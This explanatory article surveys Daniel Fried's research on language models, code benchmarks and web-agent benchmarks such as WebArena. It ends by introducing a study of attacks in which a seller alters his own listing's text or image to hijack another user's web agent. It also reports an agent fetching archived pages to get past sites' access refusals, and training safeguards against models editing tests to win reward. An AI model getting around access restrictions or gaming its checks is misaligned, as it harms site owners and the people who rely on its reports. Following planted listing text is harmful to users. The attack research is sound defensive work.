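# Daniel Fried on evaluating web agents and their vulnerability to attack

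## Who Daniel Fried is and how his research on language and code led to agents

Daniel Fried is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and particularly on how people can use ordinary language to get computers to do things such as follow a route, write a program or buy something on a website. He has helped build WebArena and other benchmarks, which compare AI systems that operate websites by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. He also co-wrote a study of how attackers can hijack such systems. Nearly all of this is joint work, and students led much of it.

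Fried studied computer science, mathematics and information science at the University of Arizona, took a master's degree at Cambridge, and did a PhD at Berkeley with Dan Klein from 2015 to 2021. His thesis was called *Learning Grounded Pragmatic Communication*. "Grounded" means tied to things outside the text, such as images, places and actions. Pragmatics is the study of how speakers choose words, and listeners interpret them, in light of context and each other's goals. His online CV (Fried, 2024) then lists a postdoc at the University of Washington alongside a visiting post at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. There he was on the team that built CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. He became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in 2022.

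Fried had a post at Meta in 2025 but may since have left. Papers from February and December 2025 list him at both Meta and Carnegie Mellon, while one from 2026 lists only Carnegie Mellon. His homepage describes him as "also a research scientist at Meta", but parts of that page date from 2023. The biography for his May 2026 Stanford talk, *Doing More with Less*, mentions only his earlier postdoc.

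### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. It generates text by choosing one of these words, adding it and predicting again. Further training makes it follow instructions, and multimodal models also take images as input. A language model can also score an existing text by calculating how probable it is, an ability that Fried's work often uses.

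On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes. A web agent is a language model connected to a browser in this way. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop. The software gives the model the request and the contents of the current page (the observation), and the model writes an action, such as a click on the search box. The software performs the click and gives the model the resulting page. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps. Because each action determines what the model sees next, one wrong click early on can make all the later steps useless.

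### Language as action

Fried came to agents from the study of conversation. His homepage describes pragmatics as "viewing language as an action that people take in context" to affect the people they talk to. For example, someone giving directions might mention a bed because she expects the word to lead the listener to the right room. The listener can work out which room she means by considering whether she would have said "bed" if she had meant the other one. Cognitive scientists model this reasoning with probabilities in the Rational Speech Acts framework, where speaker and listener each reason about the other.

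Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built that reasoning into an agent that finds its way through buildings. They used Room-to-Room, a dataset of photographed interiors with written directions averaging 29 words. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and moves to a neighbouring viewpoint, and it succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. A web agent follows the same loop with pages instead of rooms, but this agent used small networks built for the task rather than general language models.

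The team trained two of them. The follower reads directions and proposes routes. The speaker does the reverse: it takes a route and produces directions for it. When new directions arrive, the follower searches out up to 40 candidate routes, and the speaker calculates, for each, how probable those exact directions would be as a description of it. The system takes the route with the highest combined score:

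$$\text{score}(r) = P_S(d \mid r)^{\lambda} \times P_F(r \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here *d* is the directions and *r* is a route. P_F is the follower's probability for the route given the directions, and P_S is the speaker's probability for the directions given the route. The weight given to P_S is λ, which is between 0 and 1, and the best value was 0.95.

One of the paper's examples tells the agent to go through the door on the right and stop in front of the bed. The follower alone went through the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked like a bed. Here is how the formula could repair such a mistake, with invented numbers:

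| Route | Follower, P_F | Speaker, P_S | Score at λ = 0.95 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong door, ends at a table | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.024 |
| Right door, ends at a bed | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0047 | 0.020 |

The follower model gives the route that ends at the table six times the probability of the route that ends at a bed. The speaker model assigns the directions four times as much probability for the bed route as for the table route. Both of the speaker's probabilities are tiny because any particular sentence is improbable. The agent goes to the table when the two models are weighted equally, but to the bed when the speaker's weight is 0.95.

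The full system reached a success rate of 53.5% in buildings it had never seen, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method and 86.4% for people. The pragmatic scoring accounts for only part of that gain. On a separate set of unfamiliar buildings, the basic follower succeeded 19.9% of the time. Training it on extra directions the speaker had written for 178,000 new routes raised that to 24.6%. Searching for many routes and choosing among them by the follower's own score gave 30.5%, and choosing with the speaker's help gave 39.3%. Letting the agent see all around it and pick a direction, instead of turning by degrees, then raised the rate to 54.6%. The step from 30.5% to 39.3% best isolates the effect of the pragmatic scoring, because nothing else changed between the two.

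The success rate also doesn't measure how far the agent travels. Comparing 40 routes is easy if the agent can look ahead in a map, but the rules of a public competition required physically plausible movement. Fried and colleagues therefore had to make the agent walk as it searched, and its average path grew to 1,257 metres, against about 12 for a person. Tree search for web agents, which Fried later worked on, faces the same difficulty, since the agent must actually visit pages to compare possible courses of action.

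Another weakness was that the speaker was trained to imitate human directions, whether or not its own directions helped the follower learn. In *FOAM*, Dou and Peng (2022) updated the speaker based on how well the follower performed after training on the speaker's directions. Their method beat strong baselines on Room-to-Room and a related dataset.

### The same pattern in code

A request for a program is ambiguous much as directions are, and language models that write code have a further problem: the program a model considers most probable is often a bad one. The usual remedy is reranking, which means generating several candidate answers and choosing one by a second score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, took the second score from code review, where one programmer checks another's work. Tianyi Zhang led the project, with Fried among the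 seven authors. For a request *x* and a candidate program *y*, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = p(y \mid x) \times p(x \mid y)$$

The first factor, the Coder, is the probability of the program given the request. The second, the Reviewer, is the probability of the request given the program. One language model computes both probabilities; for the Reviewer, the program comes before the request in the prompt. The formula is the same as the speaker-follower formula, except that the two factors now have equal weights.

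The Coder's score favours very short programs, even functions that only return. Dividing by length overcorrects and favours long, repetitive ones. The Reviewer's score can be high for a program that merely copies the request into a comment. An empty program does badly when the two scores are multiplied, because it makes the request no easier to guess.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on six datasets, and the best version with a Reviewer beat the best version without one in 43 of the 48 pairings, by up to 17 percentage points. They also tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on the Python exercises called HumanEval. Choosing the candidate the Coder ranked highest gave 45.1% correct, which was worse than picking a candidate at random (49.2%). Adding the Reviewer raised the score to 56.7%, but correcting for length alone gave 60.2%. Doing both gave 62.5%, so the Reviewer added only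 about two points to what correcting for length achieved.

The gain shrinks further when a system can test its candidates. *DOCE (2024)*, a comparison of reranking methods, found that Coder-Reviewer scores added little once the system had run the programs against unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) and discarded those that failed. Model scores are most useful when there are no tests or running the code is impractical. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation (2025)* builds on Coder-Reviewer with CodeRSA, a method that also scores candidates without running them.

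Most code models wrote strictly from left to right, but programmers spend much of their time changing the middle of a file. Fried and Armen Aghajanyan co-led a project that trained a model to fill gaps in code (*InCoder*, 2022). They and their colleagues rearranged the training data by cutting a random stretch out of a file, leaving a marker in its place, and moving the stretch to the end, after a second copy of the marker. The model still learns to predict from left to right, but it has the code on both sides of the gap as context when it predicts the missing stretch. To use it, a programmer puts the marker wherever new code should go.

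The team tested this by deleting single lines from HumanEval functions, having the model fill them in, and running the repaired functions. The model produced a working line 48.2% of the time when it saw only the code before the gap, and 69.0% when it also saw the code after it. Generating ten lines from only the code before the gap and choosing the one that best fit the whole function raised the rate to 54.9%, about a third of the improvement from seeing both sides.

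### Scoring programs by running them

HumanEval consists of tidy exercises. To get closer to what people ask in practice, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DS-1000*, a benchmark of 1,000 data-science problems based on 451 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Five of the authors, all computer science students, spent about 1,200 hours on it in total.

DS-1000 scores programs mainly on functional correctness, meaning whether they achieve the task, whatever steps they take. The scoring software runs each program on test inputs and compares the results with the right ones. For about a fifth of the problems, it also checks the program's text, for instance to reject a slow loop where the question asked for an efficient method. Each problem has only 1.6 tests on average, but when the annotators checked by hand, they found that just 1.8% of the Codex answers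 that passed were wrong. That rate was measured on one 2022 model and may not hold for others.

The other danger was that models might have memorised the answers, because they train on web text that includes both the questions and their solutions. To test this, the team took 20 problems from a popular NumPy exercise set whose solutions people had copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex solved 72.5% of the original problems, 50.8% when the team reworded them without changing the answers, and 23.6% when the team changed the task but kept the difficulty the same, for example by replacing a maximum with a minimum. In 36% of those cases with a changed task, it still gave the answer to the old question. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a drop that large is hard to explain without memorisation, so the team altered more than half of the DS-1000 problems. The best model at the time scored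 43.3% on the finished benchmark, but that figure is now out of date.

*DSCodeBench (2025)*, a later benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for loosely defined tasks and conversational, ambiguous wording. Lai and colleagues had rewritten the questions to make them testable, but kept much of the loose wording because real users write that way. The trade-off is that a model can fail by reading a vague question differently from the annotator, and a benchmark that marks only the final program cannot give credit for asking what the user meant.

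### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Fried's more recent work with Meta moves from judging programs to training models that repair whole software projects. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts receive numerical rewards and training makes the kinds with higher rewards more likely. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from GitHub, where developers had reported a bug and later merged a fix. The model reads the report and the relevant files, then writes its own fix. The reward is −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the text of the fix resembles the developer's.

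This reward doesn't require running code, which made it practical on a large scale, since getting thousands of old projects to run takes a lot of time and resources. It is cruder than the scoring in DS-1000, because a correct repair that looks unlike the developer's receives little credit. The trained model, built on Meta's Llama 3, still solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people. That was the best result for a model of its size in February 2025, though newer systems have long since passed it. For that test the system again used proposing and scoring, writing 500 candidate fixes per problem and choosing one with automatically generated tests.

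Ten months later Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, removed the human bug reports from training. One model plays two roles. In the first it breaks a working project and supplies tests that expose the fault. In the second it sees the tests and tries to repair the damage. The reward for planting a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

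- −1 if the bug fails a series of automatic validity checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or none does
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

If one in eight attempts repairs a bug, the bug therefore earns 0.775, and if half of them do, it earns 0.1. The rule pushes the model towards bugs it can only just fix, and these get harder as the model improves.

The team also had to stop the repairing model from earning its reward without fixing the code. Before scoring, the software restores the original test files, so editing the tests doesn't help. It also deletes the project's version history, where the model could otherwise look up the undamaged code. The finished model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on human bug reports throughout. The team hopes this work will lead to what they call "superintelligent" systems,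 but they measured only an improvement in fixing bugs.

In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a group of thirteen that includes Fried, argue that the field has pursued the wrong goal. They write that agents now complete hard tasks alone, and that the obstacle to their usefulness is increasingly whether people can direct them and check their work. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' fixes are consistently longer than the reference fixes, which makes them harder to review. They also cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those did not trust the output.

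Wang and colleagues propose measuring four things besides task success. Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches what the user intended. Steerability is how well the agent changes course when the user steps in, and verifiability is how often a person judges the agent's work correctly. Adaptability is how much the agent improves from one session to the next. They treat safety as dependent on these four, chiefly on alignment and verification working together, rather than as a fifth measure.

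Three of the four measures need data on what real people want, judge and do, and the authors concede that nobody yet has enough of it. They mainly suggest simulating users, but language models told to act like people are known to be too cooperative and too much alike. The paper also answers the objection that AI will soon write all the code anyway. It argues that somebody must still decide what the software should do, and that many such decisions depend on taste or on knowledge only one person has. This argument about the future is plausible, but the paper has no experiment to settle it. The position is compatible with self-play, which Fried and two of the paper's other authors, Yuxiang Wei and Lingming Zhang, have also worked on, because a model can learn to fix bugs without human data and still need a human to say which behaviour counts as a bug.

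### What Fried says he is aiming for

In his 2024 *Statement of Career Goals*, Fried complains that current systems "make assumptions rather than asking questions", and are often either ambiguous or too wordy. He wants interfaces to model what the user knows, what she probably wants and how she is likely to read a reply. Coding tools, he argues, should ask for feedback when the user's intent is unclear or seems mistaken. They should also consider how much effort it takes her to give feedback, so that if she describes a correction in words instead of editing the code, they can infer that the edit would have been difficult for her. He also wants them to adapt to different people, including programmers who need more help with working memory. He does not discuss AI risk, regulation or timelines in the statement.

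Some of this already works on a small scale. Fried reports that in experiments with games where one player must identify an image the other has in mind, systems that asked the questions expected to yield the most information were more accurate and needed less conversation. In his 2026 Stanford talk, he described models that learned to form shorthand with a partner, as people do, and so shortened their messages by up to 41% while being understood better.

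The same aims are harder to achieve on the web. A user who types one sentence to a web agent leaves most of what she wants unsaid, and the agent may spend her money before she can correct it. In his statement, Fried calls websites a primary point of contact with the digital world for many people and presents WebArena as the first sandboxed set of realistic web tasks.

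## How WebArena and its successors test web agents

Before WebArena, researchers could test web agents on simplified sites, saved pages or the live web. Simplified sites such as WebShop, a mock online store, supported only a narrow range of tasks. The Mind2Web dataset used saved pages, so an agent could visit only pages that the data collectors had visited. Its scoring also compared the agent's actions with a reference list, so a different route to the right result counted as a mistake. Live sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, and their content changes, so two agents tested a month apart aren't tested under the same conditions.

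*WebArena* (2023), a project led by Shuyan Zhou and Frank Xu with Fried among its twelve authors, built working copies of websites that researchers can run on their own machines. To decide which sites to copy, the team reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They chose an online shop, a discussion forum, a site where programmers work on shared code, and the back office of an online store. Each copy runs on open-source software and holds data from a real counterpart such as Reddit or GitLab. The team added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, English Wikipedia and some user manuals, and wrote scripts that reset everything to the same starting state.

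### What the agent sees and does

At each step the agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. Researchers can supply that content as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a compact text version of the page that lists its elements with their roles and labels. Every element has a number, so if the "Add to Cart" button is element 1582, the agent can write an instruction to click 1582 without working out where the button is on the screen. It can also type, scroll, press keys, switch tabs and go to an address.

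The team wrote 241 task templates and filled in their blanks to make 812 tasks. In one template, the agent has to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the blanks are the names of the sites. In some tasks the agent has to find information, and in others it has to reach a particular page or make a change, such as placing an order or publishing a post. The team made a few tasks impossible on purpose. For example, the shop doesn't list a phone number, so an agent asked for one should answer that it can't find it.

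### From request to score

One task tells the agent to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the New York section, open the form for new posts, write something suitable and submit it. When the agent stops, a program looks up the newest post and checks that its address contains the name of the New York section and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can pass by any route and with a clumsily written post, but it fails if it fills in the form without submitting it.

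This is scoring by functional correctness, as in the data-science benchmark DS-1000, with the state of a website in place of a program's output. For tasks that ask for information, the software compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- **Exact matching** requires the same text, for instance the name of the customer with the most cancellations.
- **Keyword matching** requires certain items to appear somewhere in the answer, such as a customer's name and email address, whatever the wording around them.
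- **Model-judged matching** asks GPT-4 whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues used it where formats vary, as when one answer gives a walking time as "2h58min" and another as "2:58".

### The results in 2023

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24% and took less than two minutes per task on average. Half of the students' failures were slips such as giving a distance instead of a time, so a careful agent could outscore them.

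Zhou and colleagues also found that a single instruction could change the result considerably. They had told the agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing the hint had these effects on its success rate:

| GPT-4's prompt | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
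| Without the hint | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |

The hint made GPT-4 better at recognising impossible tasks, but nearly all the tasks were feasible, so its overall score fell. Two WebArena scores for the same model can therefore differ because of the prompt alone.

### Tasks that require seeing

WebArena's agents read pages as text, but people often shop by looking at pictures. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which Fried co-authored, has 910 tasks that require an agent to understand images. It keeps WebArena's shop and forum and adds a classified advertisements site with 65,955 listings. A quarter of the tasks include a picture in the request.

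Language models of the time were poor at giving exact screen positions, so the team had software draw a numbered box around everything on the page that a user could click or fill in. The agent sees the marked screenshot and selects an element by its number. Agents using this method did substantially better than the text-based agents, especially on pages with many images.

The scoring also had to handle images. One task shows a photo of a man and tells the agent to find something like what he is wearing and add it to a wish list. Many products would be correct, so the scoring software uses an image model to check whether the picture in the wish list shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. For other tasks, the software measures how similar two pictures are. In 2024, the best agent succeeded on 16.4% of the tasks, while people succeeded on 88.7%.

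### What is wrong with the scores

Later teams found many faults in WebArena, and the faults matter more as agents improve. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found ambiguous instructions or wrong reference answers in about 20% of the tasks. One task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under 20 dollars. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop can't sort by rating, so an agent that found and bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing.

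The matching rules pass some bad answers and fail some good ones. Keyword matching only checks that the right item is present, so it can pass an answer that buries that item among wrong ones. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated that problems with string matching inflate WebArena scores by 5.2%. Strict matching fails good answers that come in an unexpected form. For their July 2026 audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed recorded runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 5 of 23 on WebArena and 3 of 23 on VisualWebArena had actually succeeded. These samples are small, so the rates are imprecise, and 5 in 23 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 42%.

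In a larger audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on 165 selected WebArena tasks and had people review every failure. The scoring software had wrongly failed some successful runs, lowering success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best set-up, the review raised the number of completed tasks from 51 to 63. Both audits reviewed only failures, so they could raise a score but not lower it. The net error is therefore unknown, and probably differs between agents, since some keep to the expected format more reliably than others.

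Changes to the sites can also carry over from one task to the next, according to *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). If an agent places an order in one task, for example, the correct answer to a later question about the user's last purchase may change. Running the reset scripts after every task solves this, but it is slow. The original copy of GitLab takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and even a stripped-down version needs two or three minutes to start.

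### Repairs and a replacement

The software company ServiceNow maintains a corrected version of WebArena called *WebArena Verified*. Its developers checked all 812 tasks, clarified vague instructions and replaced the matching rules. The agent now fills in a short form with the kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and any data it found. Software converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard format before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". The scoring doesn't use a language model.

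To check actions, the software inspects a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, so researchers can rescore old runs without starting the sites again. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation also describes an agent that was asked to retrieve data and opened the right page but never reported the data. The original scoring accepted this, and the new rules prevent it. The changes cut wrongful failures by about 11% on the one agent the developers tested. The developers also offer a harder subset, which has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the documentation, so a score on it means little unless the version is clear.

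Kerboua and colleagues instead built a new benchmark. *WebArena-Pro*, from November 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including email, a sales database, a design tool and flight search. Software resets the application before every task. Each task has its own template, and 79 tasks depend on audio or video. To succeed, an agent must meet all of a task's human-written criteria. A program alone checks the result when the right answer is unambiguous. In other cases, if a simple check fails, the software tries further checks and finally uses a language model. This should let more unexpected but correct solutions pass, though each extra check could also pass an incorrect one.

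The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, each completed 62.3% of the tasks. An earlier version of the *WebArena-Pro* paper reported a best score of 37.0%. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the software around the model also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks in a basic browser agent that let it process audio and video directly, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding agent with browser tools. Tasks that span several applications are still harder. Claude Code completed 55.2% of them, compared with 65.7% of the tasks on a single site.

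### How far to trust the latest scores

Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for agents, lists published results on the original WebArena. In November 2026 the top three were WebTactix at 74.3%, OpAgent at 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%, close to the students' 78.24%. The order of the three means little because the gaps between them are smaller than the scoring errors that Gan and colleagues found. The systems also differ in their prompts and in how many steps they may take, and the WebTactix figure leaves out 13 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures would lower it to 73.2%.

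The list probably also understates what agents can do now. Its top three entries date from December 2025 to February 2026 and use older models than the best agents on *WebArena-Pro*. Few teams have a reason to run new models on a test with so many known faults. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured 74.0% for an agent that combined web search with a browser, on a random sample of 100 of the corrected tasks. The margin of error is about nine points.

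Scores on VisualWebArena have risen less. *WebChallenger* (2026) reported in June that its agent, built from small open models, scored 48.7%, and listed 52.9% for WALT, an agent that uses GPT-5. Both are far below the human score of 88.7%, but neither score shows how the newest models would do.

### Odysseys: long tasks on live sites

Most of these tasks are short and stay on one site, whereas planning a trip can take hours and involve a dozen sites. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which Fried co-wrote, therefore introduces 200 long tasks on the live web. In one, the agent must make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York, open each surgeon's official profile in its own tab, and note which hospitals appear most often.

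To find out what people do online, the team paid 248 people in the United States and Britain to label stretches of their own browsing history. They produced 2,380 descriptions, of which 696 passed quality checks. GPT-5.4 then combined related descriptions into 90 long tasks. The team wrote another 30 tasks from their own needs, and GPT-5.4 produced the other 80 from human-written examples, with people reviewing the results. The tasks are therefore less directly real than the phrase "derived from real world browsing sessions" suggests, since a language model assembled even the 90 that draw on browsing histories.

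A single pass or fail gives little information about a task with many parts, so each task has a list of requirements, about six on average. A language model looks at the screenshots and actions from the whole run and judges each requirement separately. The task counts as complete only if the agent meets all of them. People checked 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the new method matched 92.6% of their verdicts on whole tasks. An older method, in which a model gives one verdict on the whole run, matched 75.2%. The check covered only one agent, so the judge may be less accurate on others.

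Opus 4.6 did best, completing 44.5% of the tasks. It completed 97.8% of the easy ones but only 11.0% of the hard ones, which make up more than half of the benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The result also depends on a limit of 100 steps. Opus reached this limit on 39% of the tasks, often because it kept gathering information and never wrote the document the user wanted. It completed far more tasks when the team doubled the limit. GPT-5.4 sometimes failed by stopping too early, after writing a detailed plan.

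Some successful methods would worry a website's owner. When a site refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an old copy of the page from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. Jang and colleagues list this among the ways agents could get around access restrictions, but their scoring has no general penalty for it.

### Succeeding economically

Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and 2.50 dollars to use its 100 steps, and few people would wait that long for a list of surgeons. Jang and colleagues therefore also measure efficiency:

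$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *s* is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, and *n* is the number of steps it took. An agent that meets every requirement in 50 steps scores 2% on that task. So does one that meets half of them in 25 steps and gives up, which is a weakness of the measure. It shows in the results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Requirements met | Average steps | Efficiency |
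|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

GPT-5.4-mini scores as more efficient than Opus 4.6 although it completed less than a quarter as many tasks, so the measure is useful only for comparing agents that succeed about equally often. The measure also counts each call to the model as one step, even if the call includes several actions. GPT-5.4 averages two actions per call, such as typing a query and pressing enter, while Opus always receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

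In his May 2026 Stanford talk, Fried argued that agents should succeed "not just eventually, but economically". He said current agents take far more steps and produce far more text than they need to. One remedy he described is agent skill induction, in which an agent turns procedures into small reusable programs while it works. For example, an agent that has a program for searching a shop and sorting the results by price can do both with one command. Fried reports that this improved success and efficiency on web tasks. His abstract also says that the *Odysseys* tasks often take models hours, which seems inconsistent with the half-hour that Opus needed for a full run of 100 steps.

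### Live sites or copies

Live sites let researchers test agents on far more of the web, including its broken pages and pop-ups. Copies are unrealistically reliable. Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks in *WAREX*, and success rates dropped significantly. A high score on a reliable copy may therefore overstate how well an agent would do on live sites.

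But a failure on a live site may not be the agent's fault. Dong and colleagues also checked 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and found that 5 came from broken tasks. In one, a search engine returned an error and the agent then ran into a Google CAPTCHA. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of another live benchmark, found that vague tasks and differences in how teams ran them made scores hard to compare. An agent on the open web might also come across a benchmark's published answers. Jang and colleagues checked that their sites were accessible and their tasks feasible, but the sites will keep changing, so next year's scores won't be strictly comparable with the 44.5%.

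Researchers can reduce the problem by running all the agents they want to compare at the same time and repeating the runs, but they can't make mistakes on a live site harmless. *Odysseys* mostly sticks to searching and comparing, and avoids purchases and form submissions because these would have real consequences. Those are the actions where an agent's errors do users the most harm, and on WebArena's copies an agent can place an order or delete a review without harming anyone. Copied sites also let researchers test deliberate attacks on agents without harming anyone, and Fried and his colleagues later studied such attacks on VisualWebArena's sites.

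## How search improves web agents and how attackers can hijack them

Small errors add up quickly over a long task. Fried, in *Benchmarks and Tree Search for Multimodal LLM Web Agents*, a set of talk slides, calculates how quickly. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *k* steps in a row right with probability *p* to the power *k*:

| Steps in the task | 90% accuracy per step | 95% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
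|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right therefore completes only 59.87% of ten-step tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents can sometimes go back after a wrong click, and their errors tend to cluster in tasks they have misunderstood, so the table probably underestimates completion rates for a given accuracy. If the agent could repair half of its mistakes without adding steps, its effective accuracy per step would be 97.5%, and it would complete 78% of the ten-step tasks instead of 60%.

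### Trying several actions and going back

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave web agents a systematic way to make such repairs. Fried was one of the four authors. The method follows the pattern of proposing and scoring in his earlier work on directions and code, but it scores web pages that the agent has actually visited. A policy model proposes the next action, and a value function scores how promising a page is for the user's task. The search keeps a waiting list of pages, starting with the current one, and works like this:

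1. The software goes to the most promising page on the list, and the value function gives it a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is high enough, or the search has already examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent returns to the best page it found.
3. Otherwise the policy model writes 20 suggestions for the next action, and the software keeps the five most common ones.
4. The software carries out each of the five and adds the resulting pages to the list. Until its own turn comes, each new page has the score of the page that led to it.
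5. The software backtracks to the most promising page now on the list, which may be on a different branch, and the cycle starts again.

The value function is also a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments. It takes the user's request, the agent's past actions and screenshots of the pages so far, and rates the task as complete (1), incomplete but on course (0.5) or off course (0). The system runs it 20 times and averages the ratings. For example, two ratings of "complete", fourteen of "on course" and four of "off course" would give the page a score of 0.45.

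One task is to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. GPT-4o without search added the first, returned to the homepage and never found the second. With search, it backed out of branches that scored as low as 0.2 and reached a page that scored 1.0, where both items were on the list.

Search helped both models that the team tested:

| Benchmark | Model | Without search | With search |
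|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

All of these agents could take at most five actions, not counting the ones they tried during the search. Allowing more actions didn't make up for the lack of search, as GPT-4o without search reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena with a limit of 30. Another team had already reached 45.7% on WebArena without search, by improving how the model receives the page.

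### When search helps

How much search helps depends heavily on the quality of the value function. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% when the value function judged each page once, and 37.0% when it averaged 20 judgements. Koh and colleagues also tried replacing the value function with the benchmark's own scoring program, which always correctly identifies whether the task is complete. That raised the rate only to 43.5%, because in the remaining tasks the agent never reached the right page within the limits of the search.

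The gain was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, which take a person four to nine actions. Success rose from 12.7% to 22.2% on these tasks and from 10.2% to 14.9% on harder ones. The team suspects that a search five steps deep is too shallow for the harder tasks.

Later work supports the emphasis on the value function. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a small one for WebShop, the mock online store. Their agent compares a few possible actions at each step and takes the one with the best score. These are its success rates on 500 tasks:

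| Value function | GPT-3.5 proposes | GPT-4o proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the policy model made almost no difference when the value function was untrained Llama or GPT-4o. Replacing untrained Llama with GPT-4o as the value function added 14 or 15 points. Mendes and Ritter trained the small model to predict the best next action and where it would lead before giving a score. The training used about 1,500 examples from 50 practice tasks, without human demonstrations or success signals. They report that their method cost 37 times less than an earlier tree-search method. However, WebShop is much simpler than WebArena, and further rounds of training brought no improvement.

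Koh and colleagues note that search is slow in practice. A search through 20 pages can need 20 times as many calls to the model. Backtracking also takes time, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed, so the software resets the whole site and repeats the earlier actions.

The other limit is that some actions can't be undone. The agent finds out where an action leads by performing it, so in a real shop it might order a kettle just to see the next page. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise irreversible actions and stop the search from trying them, but they did not build one.

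### What an ordinary user of a site can do to an agent

Fried's slides list "search to improve safety" as future work. A value function might, for instance, give a low score to an action that doesn't serve the user. But the value function reads the same web pages as the policy model, and an attacker may have written part of them.

Wu, Shah and four colleagues (2024), including Fried, measured how much this matters. They posted the study in 2024 as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* and published it in 2025 as *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. Their threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, can see and can change, gives the attacker little power. He is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who wants someone else's agent to do something specific. He can only add text to his own listing or post, or alter one image in it too slightly for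 people to notice. He can't change the agent, its user's request, the site's design or other people's listings.

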